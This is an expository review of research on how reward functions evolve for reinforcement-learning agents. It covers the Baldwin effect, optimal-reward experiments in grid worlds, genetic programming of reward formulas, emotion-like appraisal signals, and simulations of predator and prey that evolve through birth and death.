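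Keesing and Stork, in an experiment summarized by Fernando and colleagues, found the same trade-off in neural networks that recognized handwritten digits. Evolution improved the networks' starting weights slowly when each network received very little training, because the training did too little to smooth the fitness landscape. It was also slow when they received a lot, because a network could do well from almost any starting weights. Evolution was much faster when the amount of training varied randomly between networks, because some had little time to learn and their inherited weights still mattered.

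The hiding effect favours inherited rewards. If every agent can quickly learn the right behaviour from a good reward, there is little selection for action genes that make the behaviour inborn. Selection still acts on the reward genes, because an agent with a bad reward learns the wrong thing. Shielding has the opposite result, since good inborn behaviour removes the selection pressure to keep the reward. A population can move from hiding to shielding if learning reduces fitness enough for inborn behaviour to evolve.

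The shift from inherited goals to inborn behaviour may have been unusually easy for Ackley and Littman's agents, and could be much harder for animals. In the simulation, learning adjusts the same action weights that the genome encodes, so a mutation can directly reproduce a learned change. Animals' genes don't correspond so neatly to behaviour. Downing contrasts the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain with 30,000 to 40,000 genes, the estimate at the time, and argues that specific learned behaviours have no obvious route into the genome. A few genes might improve a child's memory for sequences, for example, but they couldn't encode a chess opening.

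### Later tests with neural networks

More recent experiments have tested the Baldwin effect in larger networks, but they evolve starting weights or learning settings, not rewards. So they can show whether evolution prepares a network to learn, but not whether an inherited reward later gives way to inborn behaviour.

Fernando and colleagues evolved the starting weights and learning settings of networks that had to adapt quickly to one of several related tasks. In one set of tasks, a simulated cheetah had to run at a different target speed in each of ten episodes. The network learned during each episode, then returned to its inherited weights before the next. Its fitness was the total reward from all ten episodes, so slow learning lowered it.

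They also had networks fit a sine wave whose height and position changed from task to task. A network that couldn't learn could at best evolve to produce the average wave, so evolution had to favour weights from which a few steps of learning could reach any of the waves. Across their tasks, evolving the starting weights was competitive with a leading method that uses calculus to find good ones, although that method needed less data in simple cases. The evolved networks had strong biases that helped them learn, rather than just a fixed behaviour.

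Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, found an even larger gap between being ready to learn and performing well before any training. They trained each network briefly, then measured its performance and let the best reproduce. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with small random changes.

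On a pole-balancing task, networks from 2,000 generations of this process kept the pole up for an average of 5 steps without further training. Untrained networks kept it up for 7, and networks trained by ordinary evolution or ordinary learning reached the maximum of 1,000. The process sped up learning on another task, matching items such as plants and animals with their attributes. A network without evolved weights needed 1,597 passes through the training data to reach the target, but after 4,000 generations the number fell to 148.

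Midler and Pan Vazquez regard the faster learning as support for the Baldwin effect. It fits the broad idea that evolution and learning help each other, but the pole-balancing networks don't show the second phase, in which learned behaviour becomes inborn. This may be because they scored each network only after training, so poor performance at birth didn't directly lower its fitness. In Ackley and Littman's world, an agent has to find food and avoid carnivores while it is still learning, so newborns that already know what to do have an advantage.

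## Why can another reward produce more fitness than rewarding fitness itself?

Evolution selects for having descendants, but people also find eating, playing and exploring rewarding. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels asked why people have "utility for anything else". They answered that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best by valuing only descendants, but an agent without that understanding can gain from valuing intermediate steps, such as eating.

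Barto names their question as an inspiration for his work on evolved rewards in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012). Singh, Lewis and Barto turned it into a search for the reward that produces the highest expected fitness in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), and developed the idea with Jonathan Sorg in 2010.

### Why the best reward can't do worse

The fitness-based reward is one of the candidates in the search, so the best candidate gives an agent at least as much expected fitness as the fitness-based reward does. It gives more if any candidate is better than the fitness-based reward. In the earlier example of a learner and a box, a bonus of 0.1 for opening the box raised the number of meals from about 33 to 50.

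This argument holds for any learner and any world, but only for the true best reward. Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that a search in practice only approximates that reward. It can also pick a reward that scored well by luck. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards those that score well. The three finalists scored between 0.68 and 0.71 during the search, but only 0.50 to 0.60 when Metoyer trained new agents with fresh random seeds.

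Singh and colleagues point out that fitness is measured over an agent's whole life, including the early period when it behaves poorly because it is still learning. A reward that speeds up learning can therefore produce more fitness than the fitness-based reward, even if both would eventually lead to equally good behaviour. Some learners also can't find the best policy however long they live, because of what they can't sense or compute. Singh and colleagues accept that the fitness-based reward would be enough for a learner with unlimited time, an unchanging world and a method that is sure to find the best policy.

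Singh and colleagues tested the argument in two small simulated worlds without running an evolutionary algorithm. In the boxes experiment, they searched almost exhaustively, trying each of the 54,000 rewards with several learning rates and exploration rates and keeping the best result for each reward. Their experiments can therefore identify rewards that selection would favour, but can't show whether evolution would find them.

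### The boxes experiment

The world is a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four connected rooms. Two boxes stay in two of the corners for the agent's whole life. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, which lets any food escape, so the agent has to eat on the step right after opening it. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. A meal adds 1 to fitness and satisfies the agent for one step. The agent is hungry the rest of the time.

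The agents used Q-learning and started with values close to zero. In one condition, every closed box contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of both boxes. Singh and colleagues counted a reward as fitness-based if it had one value for having just eaten and a single lower value for everything else.

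| Agent and boxes | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
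| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Averaged over 200 sampled environments, the best reward produced more meals than the best fitness-based reward in both conditions. The reason is clearest when food comes late. The fitness-based reward is then −0.01 at every step in the first half of life, whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to learn about boxes. With the best reward, a hungry agent gets −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box is therefore penalized 0.04 less than anything else the agent can do, so the agent learns where the boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them.

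When food appears at step 10,000, this agent already has most of the skills it needs, and it eats at a nearly constant rate from then on. The agent with the fitness-based reward eats rarely at first and then more often, because it still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

The best reward also led agents to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent that alternates eats more than one that waits. With the fitness-based reward, agents mostly waited beside one box until it closed.

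When a reward led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, they had too little time left to eat. The 2009 paper describes a similar balance in a world with food and water, where agents rewarded too strongly for quenching thirst did not eat often enough.

The small penalties for hunger also push the agent to explore. Its estimates start near zero, so an action it has tried while hungry soon looks slightly worse than one it hasn't. Fitness-based rewards that give 0 for hunger lack this effect, which is probably why the best reward beat the best of them by a large margin. So part of the advantage over a reward of 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise comes from the scale of the numbers and would not require a reward for opening boxes.

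### The foraging experiment

The second world is a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only when standing on the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

This agent doesn't use Q-learning. It counts what has followed each action in each state, turns the counts into a model of the world, and plans with that model at every step. Its reward has two parts:

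reward = (weight for eating) × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + (weight for novelty) × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The novelty term is 0 if the agent repeats the action immediately, 0.5 after 2 steps, and 0.9 after 10.

Only the ratio and signs of the two weights affect this agent's behaviour, so Singh and colleagues did not need to vary the weights' overall size in their search. The best reward had a weight of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. Over 200 sampled environments, agents with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for agents that moved at random and only 1.1 for agents with the fitness-based reward.

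The fitness-based reward does worse than random movement because of a flaw in the agent's model. At first, every action looks equally worthless, so the agent wanders at random until it finds and eats a worm. The next worm can't be in the same place, but the model now records one visit to that square when a worm was there. The agent goes back, finds nothing, and lowers its estimate of finding a worm there, but even one success in a hundred visits keeps the estimate above zero. It has never found a worm in the other corridors, so its model gives it no reason to try them, and it keeps returning to the same square.

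The average of 1.1 worms fits this account, since most agents would eat once and then get stuck. More time hardly helps. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a version that ran for 200,000 steps, in which agents with the fitness-based reward ate fewer than two worms on average.

Under the novelty reward, each fruitless visit makes the actions that led there less rewarding than actions the agent hasn't taken for a while. The agent therefore moves on and searches the corridors systematically, even though its model still predicts worms in the wrong place. It never stops exploring, which is right because the food keeps moving. A potential-based shaping reward couldn't produce this lasting change in behaviour because it leaves the best policies unchanged.

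### When the advantage disappears

If another reward helps by making up for a weakness in the learner, the gain should disappear once the learner no longer has that weakness. Sorg and colleagues tested this by letting the agent see the worm and limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that planned eight or more steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and no reward did better than the fitness-based one. An agent that didn't plan at all moved at random regardless of its reward. Between these extremes, the novelty reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

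Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward. They also found that a better reward may only partly make up for an agent's limits. With the worm hidden again, the best reward led to 0.075 worms per step in the long version of the experiment, while an agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked reached 0.115.

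How long an agent lives also matters. Sorg's thesis describes a world in which an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm past several barriers to a pond and eat a fish, worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg looked for the best reward for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. With the best reward, agents switched to fishing if they lived for at least 26,000 steps. With the best version of the fitness-based reward, they switched only if they lived for at least 40,000.

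For agents that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly encouraged eating worms and punished eating fish, although a fish added 25 times as much fitness. These agents could have learned to fish, but would have had too little time left to benefit. A good reward can therefore contradict the fitness measure, and it can become a bad one if the agent lives longer than the search assumed.

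### What belongs in the reward

Singh and colleagues propose that the reward captures what is true in every environment (food comes from boxes), while each agent's value function captures what is true only in its own (where the boxes are).

Barto applies the same reasoning to animals. If food tends to grow in places that look a certain way, evolution could make the sight of such places rewarding. It wouldn't make a particular spot rewarding unless food stayed there for many generations.

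The agent's own make-up also stays the same across environments. This may explain why evolution would favour rewards for novelty, which depend on what the agent has already experienced. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity and play differ from eating only in that they benefit reproduction less directly.

A small experiment by Sorg and colleagues suggests that a reward can reflect a learner's weakness. They built two worlds that broke an assumption in the agent's model. One had a dark room whose two squares looked identical to the agent, and the other had a fan that blew it backwards. In both, the best reward penalised going where the model predicted badly. When they used the dark-room reward in the fan world, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, almost as many as with the fan world's best reward (0.081) and more than twice as many as with the fitness-based reward (0.034).

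Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, ran a larger test using gradients instead of evolution. They trained a neural network to produce rewards that would help untrained agents over a whole lifetime. In one world, object B was always harmful, while the values of A and C changed from one lifetime to the next. The learned rewards discouraged visits to B and encouraged the agent to try both A and C, then favour the better one.

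Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents. The learned reward still helped when they swapped left with right and up with down, and when they let agents also move diagonally. It also helped agents that used Q-learning, although the reward network had been trained with a different learning method. Policies transferred directly did badly when the directions were swapped. When nothing changed, however, the best transferred policy beat the learned reward, because an agent that inherits only a reward starts by acting randomly.

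These results support storing goals in the reward and skills in the policy, but they make it less clear how to separate what is constant across lifetimes from what is particular to one. The reward network had a memory of the agent's whole life, so it could track which object was better in that lifetime. Under the original proposal, the agent's value function would have learned which object was better.

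### How much the designers supplied

The 2009 and 2010 experiments are weaker evidence for the division of labour than for the claim that another reward can beat the fitness-based one. In the boxes world, Singh and colleagues excluded the agent's location from the reward, so none of the 54,000 candidates could favour particular places. A reward for visiting corners might have helped in every environment, since boxes stood only in corners.

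They also chose the world's details to bring out the effect. They set the probability of a box closing by experiment, so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. In the foraging world, they included the novelty term themselves because they expected systematic exploration to help, and used the search to find its weight. The worlds are also tiny, with 36 squares in one and 9 in the other. Zheng and colleagues attribute the simplicity of the early rewards to the amount of computation that exhaustive search requires.

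Sorg and colleagues also tested one task they hadn't built, a standard problem called Acrobot. An agent swings a two-part arm by applying force at the joint between the parts, and must raise the tip above a line as quickly as possible. The usual reward is −1 per step. Adding a reward for the tip's height improved learning at every setting except the one where the agent's value function was too coarse to use the information. But they again chose the useful feature, here the tip's height, by hand.

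Metoyer's experiment shows how much the choice of features can matter, even with a modern deep-learning agent. The reward found by the search could depend on only four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing the state of a door or box. On a task that the search hadn't used, agents learned better with this reward than with the task's own reward, and solved the task in 4 of 20 runs. With a hand-designed reward for exploring, picking up keys and opening the locked door, agents succeeded in all 20 runs. The two rewards also differed in how quickly they renewed, so the choice of events may not explain the whole gap.

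### Where the agent comes from

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe a limit that larger worlds and richer features wouldn't remove. They accept that evolution seems to explain where an organism's rewards come from, but argue that it doesn't explain what makes something an agent. Natural selection needs things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't by itself explain how such things began.

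Hamidi and Deacon look for that explanation in thermodynamics and the origin of life. A living thing has to keep taking in energy and material to stay alive, and they think a theory of goals should start from this need. They favour theories in which life began with metabolism over theories in which it began with a molecule like RNA, because a molecule that carries information is useless without something to read it. They consider such a theory necessary but not sufficient for understanding human agency.

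Singh and colleagues don't explain how the learner arose, because their formula takes the learner and the fitness function as given. In their simulations, hunger is one of the inputs to the reward, but an agent that never eats lives as long as one that eats hundreds of meals. The comparison between rewards still holds, since it doesn't depend on how the learner arose, but these limits count against treating the simulations as a full account of why animals want anything.

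## What do reward functions look like when they evolve as programs?

Singh and colleagues could search the possible rewards for their boxes world almost exhaustively because each reward was a short table of numbers. As the tables get longer, there are soon too many to search. Two yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, make four situations. With ten possible values for each situation, there are 10,000 rewards to try. If the reward can also depend on which of 36 squares the agent is on, there are 144 situations and 10¹⁴⁴ rewards.

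A formula can cover all these situations in a few symbols. For instance, if x and y run from 0 to 5 on a 6 × 6 grid, |x − 2.5| × |y − 2.5| gives 6.25 in every corner and 0.25 on the four middle squares. Genetic programming evolves formulas like this one, as well as longer programs.

### Cutting and joining programs

Genetic programming follows the usual outer loop. Bai and colleagues explain that it treats a program as data when varying it, then runs the program to score it. Many systems store a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs at the tips. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new one, and recombination swaps branches between two parents.

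Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used PushGP, partly because it can in principle search all computable functions. PushGP evolves programs in Push, a language built for this purpose. As Spector explains in *Genetic Programming with Push*, Push programs pass data through stacks, or piles of values, one for each data type. An instruction takes what it needs from the top and puts its result back there.

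Here is an invented reward in this style:

`fed  thirsty  −0.05  ×  +`

The input "fed" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and "thirsty" is 1 when the agent is thirsty. The first three items each put a number on the stack. The × multiplies the top two, and the + adds the result to "fed". The number left on top is the reward, so the agent gains 1 for a meal and loses 0.05 for each thirsty step.

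A mutation from −0.05 to −0.06 hardly changes this reward, but deleting the × reverses its meaning. The + then adds "thirsty" to −0.05 and leaves "fed" unused at the bottom of the stack. The agent now gets 0.95 for every thirsty step and −0.05 for every other step, so it learns not to drink.

Push skips any instruction that lacks the values it needs, so most random changes produce a program that still runs. The program may be a terrible reward function, but selection can keep or discard it based on its score.

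### The hungry-thirsty world

Niekum tested the method in a world devised by Singh, Lewis and Barto. It is a 6 × 6 grid with walls, food in one corner and water in another. That makes 12 possible layouts, and the layout stays fixed for an agent's life. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty. A drink removes thirst for one step, after which thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. A meal removes hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness.

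Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent has to drink and then reach the food before it gets thirsty again. If no wall lengthens the route, it arrives without thirst 59% of the time when food and water are in neighbouring corners, 5 moves apart, and 35% of the time when they are in opposite corners, 10 moves apart. With the fitness-based reward, a Q-learning agent learns the value of water only from meals that happened to follow a drink.

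Niekum scored each program by the fitness of agents that learned from it, over many layouts. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward produced more fitness than either the fitness-based reward or the best reward from exhaustive search. Niekum attributes the improvement over exhaustive search to finer numbers, since the exhaustive search could use only a fixed set of values. A finer set would probably have narrowed the gap. The program form can't explain the improvement, because a reward based on two yes-or-no facts has at most four values, however long the program is, so both methods were in effect choosing those values.

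Programs are more useful when the reward can also depend on the agent's x and y position. The search with these inputs lagged behind the simpler one until about the tenth generation, then overtook it and ended with a slightly better reward. Niekum also added two or four useless inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, which slowed the search relatively little. This is encouraging for designers who don't know which inputs matter, although a 36-square world is an easy test.

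The fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), suggests that searching for a reward function may be especially useful when the environment varies between agents' lives, when it changes over time, or when lives are short. William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, describes the gain in an unchanging environment as slight, though statistically significant. The gain was larger when the environment changed or the agents had short lives, as one would expect if a good reward function mainly saves learning time.

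*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) used a gradient method instead of evolution for the simplest of these rewards. Such a method can tune a number like −0.05, but it can't insert or delete a multiplication sign.

### Rewards that resemble emotions

A reward program can also take inputs from the learner itself. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the method of Niekum and colleagues for agents that hunt prey on small grids and can't perceive everything they need to know. The programs could use quantities such as the number of visits to a state, the learned value of an action and the estimated distance to a goal, and their fitness was the number of prey caught.

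Sequeira and colleagues then examined the fittest rewards and extracted five signals:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fitness | The external reward the agent expects for an action |
| Value | The long-term reward it expects from the action |
| Advantage | How good the action is compared with the best one available |
| Predictability | How likely the action is to lead to a given state |
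| Novelty | How new a state is, on a negative scale |

Sequeira and colleagues tested the signals in larger worlds based on the game Pac-Man. Each reward was a weighted sum of the five signals, and they sampled many combinations of weights to find good ones. The resulting rewards guided agents better than the external reward alone. The signals therefore transferred to a new task, but the researchers had to search for the weights again.

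Sequeira and colleagues also compared the signals with appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that emotions arise when a person evaluates a situation, for example as new, pleasant or manageable. They found that the signals corresponded to several such dimensions, and took this as support for the idea that emotion-like evaluation helps an agent make decisions. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) repeats this interpretation and lists pleasantness, novelty and the ability to cope among the matches.

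The search selected for captured prey, not for likeness to emotion, which supports this reading. The likeness is therefore more informative than it would be in Sequeira, Melo and Paiva's other study (2014), where they built four features from appraisal theories into the reward by hand.

But the search could combine only the quantities its designers supplied. These already measured familiarity, expected benefit and distance from a goal, so any useful combination was likely to look like an appraisal. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, notes a large overlap between appraisal dimensions and the features researchers use for intrinsic motivation. None of the five signals concerns other agents, so the social dimension of appraisal has no counterpart.

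*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) goes further in criticizing the hand-built version, where "novelty" amounts to a standard exploration bonus and lack of "control" is the Bellman error, the mismatch between a learner's current estimate and the one implied by its next step. The emotional names don't change the algorithm. The same objection applies to the evolved signals, since value, advantage and transition probabilities are all ordinary quantities in reinforcement learning.

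In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens shows that such labels can fit more than one quantity. An agent's sense of control could be the difference in value between its current situation and the next, which reflects how well it has learned the world. It could equally be the difference in value between the best and worst next situations, which reflects how much its choice matters. Broekens proposes testing signals against known features of emotion. For example, a signal that represents fear should fade when something that once caused harm stops doing so.

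Sequeira and colleagues' results show that rewards can usefully depend on what the learner has experienced and come to expect. They are much weaker evidence that evolution discovered emotions. That evidence would be stronger if the search could also have used many quantities unrelated to appraisal and had still selected these five.

### One evolved reward, line by line

*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) evolved reward formulas for harder tasks, including simulated robots and an Atari game. The population had 50 members. In the robot experiments, half were learners, each with its own reward tree built from arithmetic, trigonometry and simple conditions. The other half were neural-network policies that evolved directly. Both groups added their experience to a shared memory, and the learners trained on it. The learners never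 received the environment's own reward. Its total over an episode was used only as the fitness score.

Sheikh and colleagues trained on four simulated bodies for 150 million frames, with five random seeds each. On three, the mixed population did substantially better than directly evolved policies alone. On the fourth, a simple swimmer, direct evolution learned slightly faster. Learners with evolved rewards but no directly evolved partners failed to find good policies for any of the four bodies, though they reached the maximum score in two simple games, Catcher and PixelCopter.

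These comparisons don't isolate the value of the evolved rewards. The mixed population included learners, which direct evolution lacked, and a control with random, unselected reward trees would have shown how much the evolved trees contributed. A rival method that added a curiosity bonus to the environment's reward failed on all four bodies. It used a learning algorithm that Sheikh and colleagues call state of the art for such tasks, so the bonus or its settings may have hurt its performance.

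In PixelCopter, the player steers a helicopter past blocks, a floor and a ceiling. Sheikh and colleagues print one reward from the end of training as an example. With names in place of symbols and redundant terms removed, it amounts to this:

```
p      = min( tan(cos(block distance)), cos(ceiling distance) )
a      = −|action − p|
m      = max( 1, floor distance, action,
              position × block bottom,
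              block top × (block bottom − 1) )
b      = m / 10 if position is negative, otherwise action²
match  = 1 if a equals b, otherwise 0
reward = min( action / 10, match )
```

1. The value p mixes two distances using trigonometric functions.
2. The value a is minus an absolute value, so it is never above 0.
3. The value m is at least 1, because 1 is in the list.
4. The value b is therefore either at least 0.1 or a square, so it is never below 0.
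5. Since a is never positive and b is never negative, they can match only when both are 0. That requires the action to be 0.
6. If the action is 1, there is no match and the reward is 0. If the action is 0, the reward is the smaller of 0 and the match, which is also 0.

So if the game's two actions have the usual codes of 0 and 1, this reward is zero in every state. If one action had a negative code, the reward would penalize that action by the same amount in every state. The blocks, the floor, the ceiling and the helicopter's position make no difference in either case. Sheikh and colleagues write that the formula appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of position, but the later steps cancel them out.

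An agent can't learn to fly from a reward like this. The printed code may contain an error, and Sheikh and colleagues don't present it as their best reward. The tree may also have survived because its learner scored well for other reasons. Their published algorithm sets up each learner's networks at the start and lists no step that resets them when the trees change. A new tree could therefore get credit for skills the learner acquired under an older one, much as good inborn behaviour protects a bad reward from selection in Ackley and Littman's world.

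### What readable code leaves out

Sheikh and colleagues claim only that their rewards are easier to analyse than a neural network, not that they are interpretable. The PixelCopter reward has 22 operations, while the curiosity method computes its bonus with three networks that have 5,634 parameters. They suggest that if a policy became unstable, an engineer might trace the cause to a few operations. The example supports this, since a few lines of algebra show that the reward does nothing. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) likewise value reward code written by language models because people can inspect and verify it.

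A reader can tell from a reward function's code what it rewards or penalizes, but not what an agent will learn from it. In Sorg's experiment, for instance, the reward function that penalized short-lived agents for eating fish would look like a mistake to anyone who didn't know the agents' lifespan.

Sequeira and colleagues' signals depend on the learner even more directly. Advantage, for instance, is zero for the action that the agent currently rates best and negative for the others. Two agents can therefore receive very different penalties for the same move in the same state, depending on what each has learned. With a positive weight, this signal also discourages an agent from trying actions that it rates poorly, including any that it has misjudged.

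An engineer can find out what a part of an evolved reward does by deleting it, training new agents from scratch, and comparing their fitness with that of agents trained on the full reward. The deletion is easy because the reward is a program, but each test requires more training runs, and the result holds only for the kind of learner tested.

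## Which rewards evolve when agents must find food and survive?

The searches in the previous two sections ranked rewards by a score that researchers chose, such as the number of meals eaten or prey caught. Animals' rewards evolved without such a score. Some simulations imitate this by letting agents eat, reproduce and die, so that a reward spreads if the agents that inherit it leave more offspring. A reward for eating evolves reliably in most of these simulations, but rewards for movement, company and danger often differ between runs of the same simulation.

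### Agents with internal needs

Early work on internal needs still used a designer's score. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* (2005), Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues built agents with one or two drives, such as a need for energy. Each drive has ten levels, from 0.1 to 1.0 (fully satisfied), and each action raises or lowers it by 0.1 or leaves it unchanged. In one version, the genome is a table of rewards for changes in the drives, and the agent uses Q-learning to discover which action causes which change.

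After at least 10,000 cycles of learning, each agent started again from the lowest level and scored points for satisfying its drives and keeping them satisfied. Mistakes it made during learning did not lower its score.

For comparison, Damoulas and colleagues evolved the values of actions directly, without learning. Both methods produced perfect agents when there was one drive and the world was stable. But when there were two drives and agents had to choose the best action every time in the test, direct evolution had found no perfect agent after 50,000 generations.

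The difference was clearest when the effect of every action reversed each generation. Populations with evolved rewards fluctuated at first and then reached the top score repeatedly, while directly evolved ones stayed low and unstable. Even when the reversals came 600 generations apart, the directly evolved populations' scores fell suddenly at each one. The evolved rewards kept working after the reversals because, as in Littman and Ackley's changing worlds, the effects of actions changed but the value of satisfying a drive did not.

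In *Evolving A Sense Of Valency*, Damoulas (2004) found that the evolved rewards depended strongly on the fitness function and the learner's discount factor, so they were not simply a measure of the agents' needs.

In later simulations with an unstable environment, rewards based on internal drives worked better than rewards based on what the agent perceives, and better than rewards based on both. This is likely because an object's appearance can stop predicting its effect, whereas a change in a drive is the effect itself.

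### Selection without a score

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) drops the score. Its agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area and eat food by touching it. Each meal adds 1 unit of energy, which lasts 1,000 steps at rest and about 300 at full force.

At every step, each agent has a small chance of dying, which rises with age and hunger, and a small chance of having a child, which rises with stored energy. An agent with 20 units of energy is only about a fifth more likely to have a child at any step than an agent with 10. The child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a mutated copy of its parent's reward. The child's policy starts out random, so it has to learn to forage.

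As in Ackley and Littman's world, one reward becomes more common than another if its carriers have more children before they die, without any direct comparison of the two. How many children they have depends partly on which other agents are eating the same food. A good reward can vanish if its only carrier dies young. The whole population can also die out, which ends the search.

The designers still influence the outcome by setting how much energy agents need to live. When Kanagawa and Doya raised the energy used at rest by half, 3 of 10 populations died out within about a million steps. When they doubled it, 9 of 10 did. They ran their main experiments with rates of energy use at which every test population had survived.

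### Food and movement

The reward in this world has two parts:

reward = (food weight) × (meals eaten) + 0.01 × (movement weight) × (force used)

Both weights start near zero, and mutation can move them anywhere between −10 and 10. Kanagawa and Doya ran the main version five times, for about ten million steps (300 to 400 generations) each. In all five runs the food weight became positive in nearly all agents, and most ended with a weight above 4.

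Kanagawa and Doya expected a negative movement weight, because moving costs energy. The weight became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. They suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns that have never eaten, and so have received no food reward, by making them travel, which may lead them to food. The novelty reward in the worm-foraging experiment similarly kept agents searching.

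The same reward is a potentially large distraction for an adult that already forages well. The average agent ate about once in 1,000 steps, so a movement reward of 0.01 per step would add up to 10 between meals. Kanagawa and Doya therefore suggest letting rewards change as an agent grows up.

They also varied the size of the area and the position of the food:

| World | Average lifetime (steps) | Meals per 1,000 steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
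|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Main version | 6,310 | 1.0 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Larger area | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Similar split, slightly lower |
| Smaller area | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food around the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Little change | Little change |
| Food patch that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.96 | Positive | Mostly negative |

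Rewards evolved least where food was easiest to find. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, since agents could eat well with almost any reward. But agents in the two easy worlds also lived 12 to 19 times as long as in the main version, so the reward weights had far fewer generations to evolve in ten million steps.

Surviving on the moving patch was about as hard as surviving in the main version, so difficulty doesn't explain why its agents evolved a dislike of movement. Kanagawa and Doya think clustered food makes learning more important, which favours rewards that save energy.

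In two further worlds, agents could tell ordinary food from a second kind. The reward weight for ordinary food became strongly positive in both. In one world, the second kind was poor food, worth only 0.2 units, and its weight ended up anywhere from negative to positive. In the other, it was poison, which drained energy, and its weight was positive in most runs.

A dislike of poor food could be useful because it leaves more time for better food. It is harder to see how a liking for poison would help. The agents survived despite it, probably because their reward for ordinary food was larger and the poison reduced their number of offspring too little for selection to remove the liking. An evolved reward can therefore persist without being useful, and a single run isn't enough to tell whether a reward helped.

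### Fear and company

Predators put much stronger pressure on rewards. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let up to 450 prey and 50 predators evolve together. Prey eat plants, and a predator that catches a prey gains 60% of the prey's energy. Both species have four reward weights, for eating, moving, being close to prey and being close to predators. In prey, a negative weight on being close to predators acts as fear, and a positive weight on being close to other prey acts as a social reward.

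These are the results of five runs, each lasting about 490 generations of prey and 50 of predators:

| Reward for | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Positive | Positive |
| Moving | Positive | Positive in some runs, negative in others |
| Being close to prey | Positive in most runs | Positive in most runs, near zero in two |
| Being close to predators | Mostly negative in three runs, mostly positive in two | Mostly positive |

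In the two runs where most prey evolved to like predators, the prey also evolved to like each other strongly. Kanagawa and Doya suspected that living in groups had made individual escape less necessary. They looked for evidence in another run, where the prey had split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lineage had mostly positive weights on predators and lived in larger groups. The other was more fearful, lived more alone and turned away more sharply from nearby predators. The two coexisted for millions of steps, until the fearful lineage became larger between steps 8 and 9 million.

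The split shows that two different rewards can persist side by side. It is weaker evidence that groups protected the fearless prey, because the lineages differed in both weights. Raising each lineage alone, with and without its social reward, would test this directly.

When predators had wider mouths, which made prey easier to catch, the prey evolved more fear, a stronger social reward and a weaker reward for food. The wide-mouthed predators evolved a *negative* reward for eating in most runs. In one run, predators with strong rewards for eating and for approaching prey died out soon after the prey population collapsed, so Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating may keep hunting sustainable.

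One problem with that explanation is that a restrained predator bears the whole loss of a missed meal, while all the predators share the prey it spares. Wide-mouthed predators may instead catch enough prey by bumping into them, so their reward for eating hardly matters and can drift below zero.

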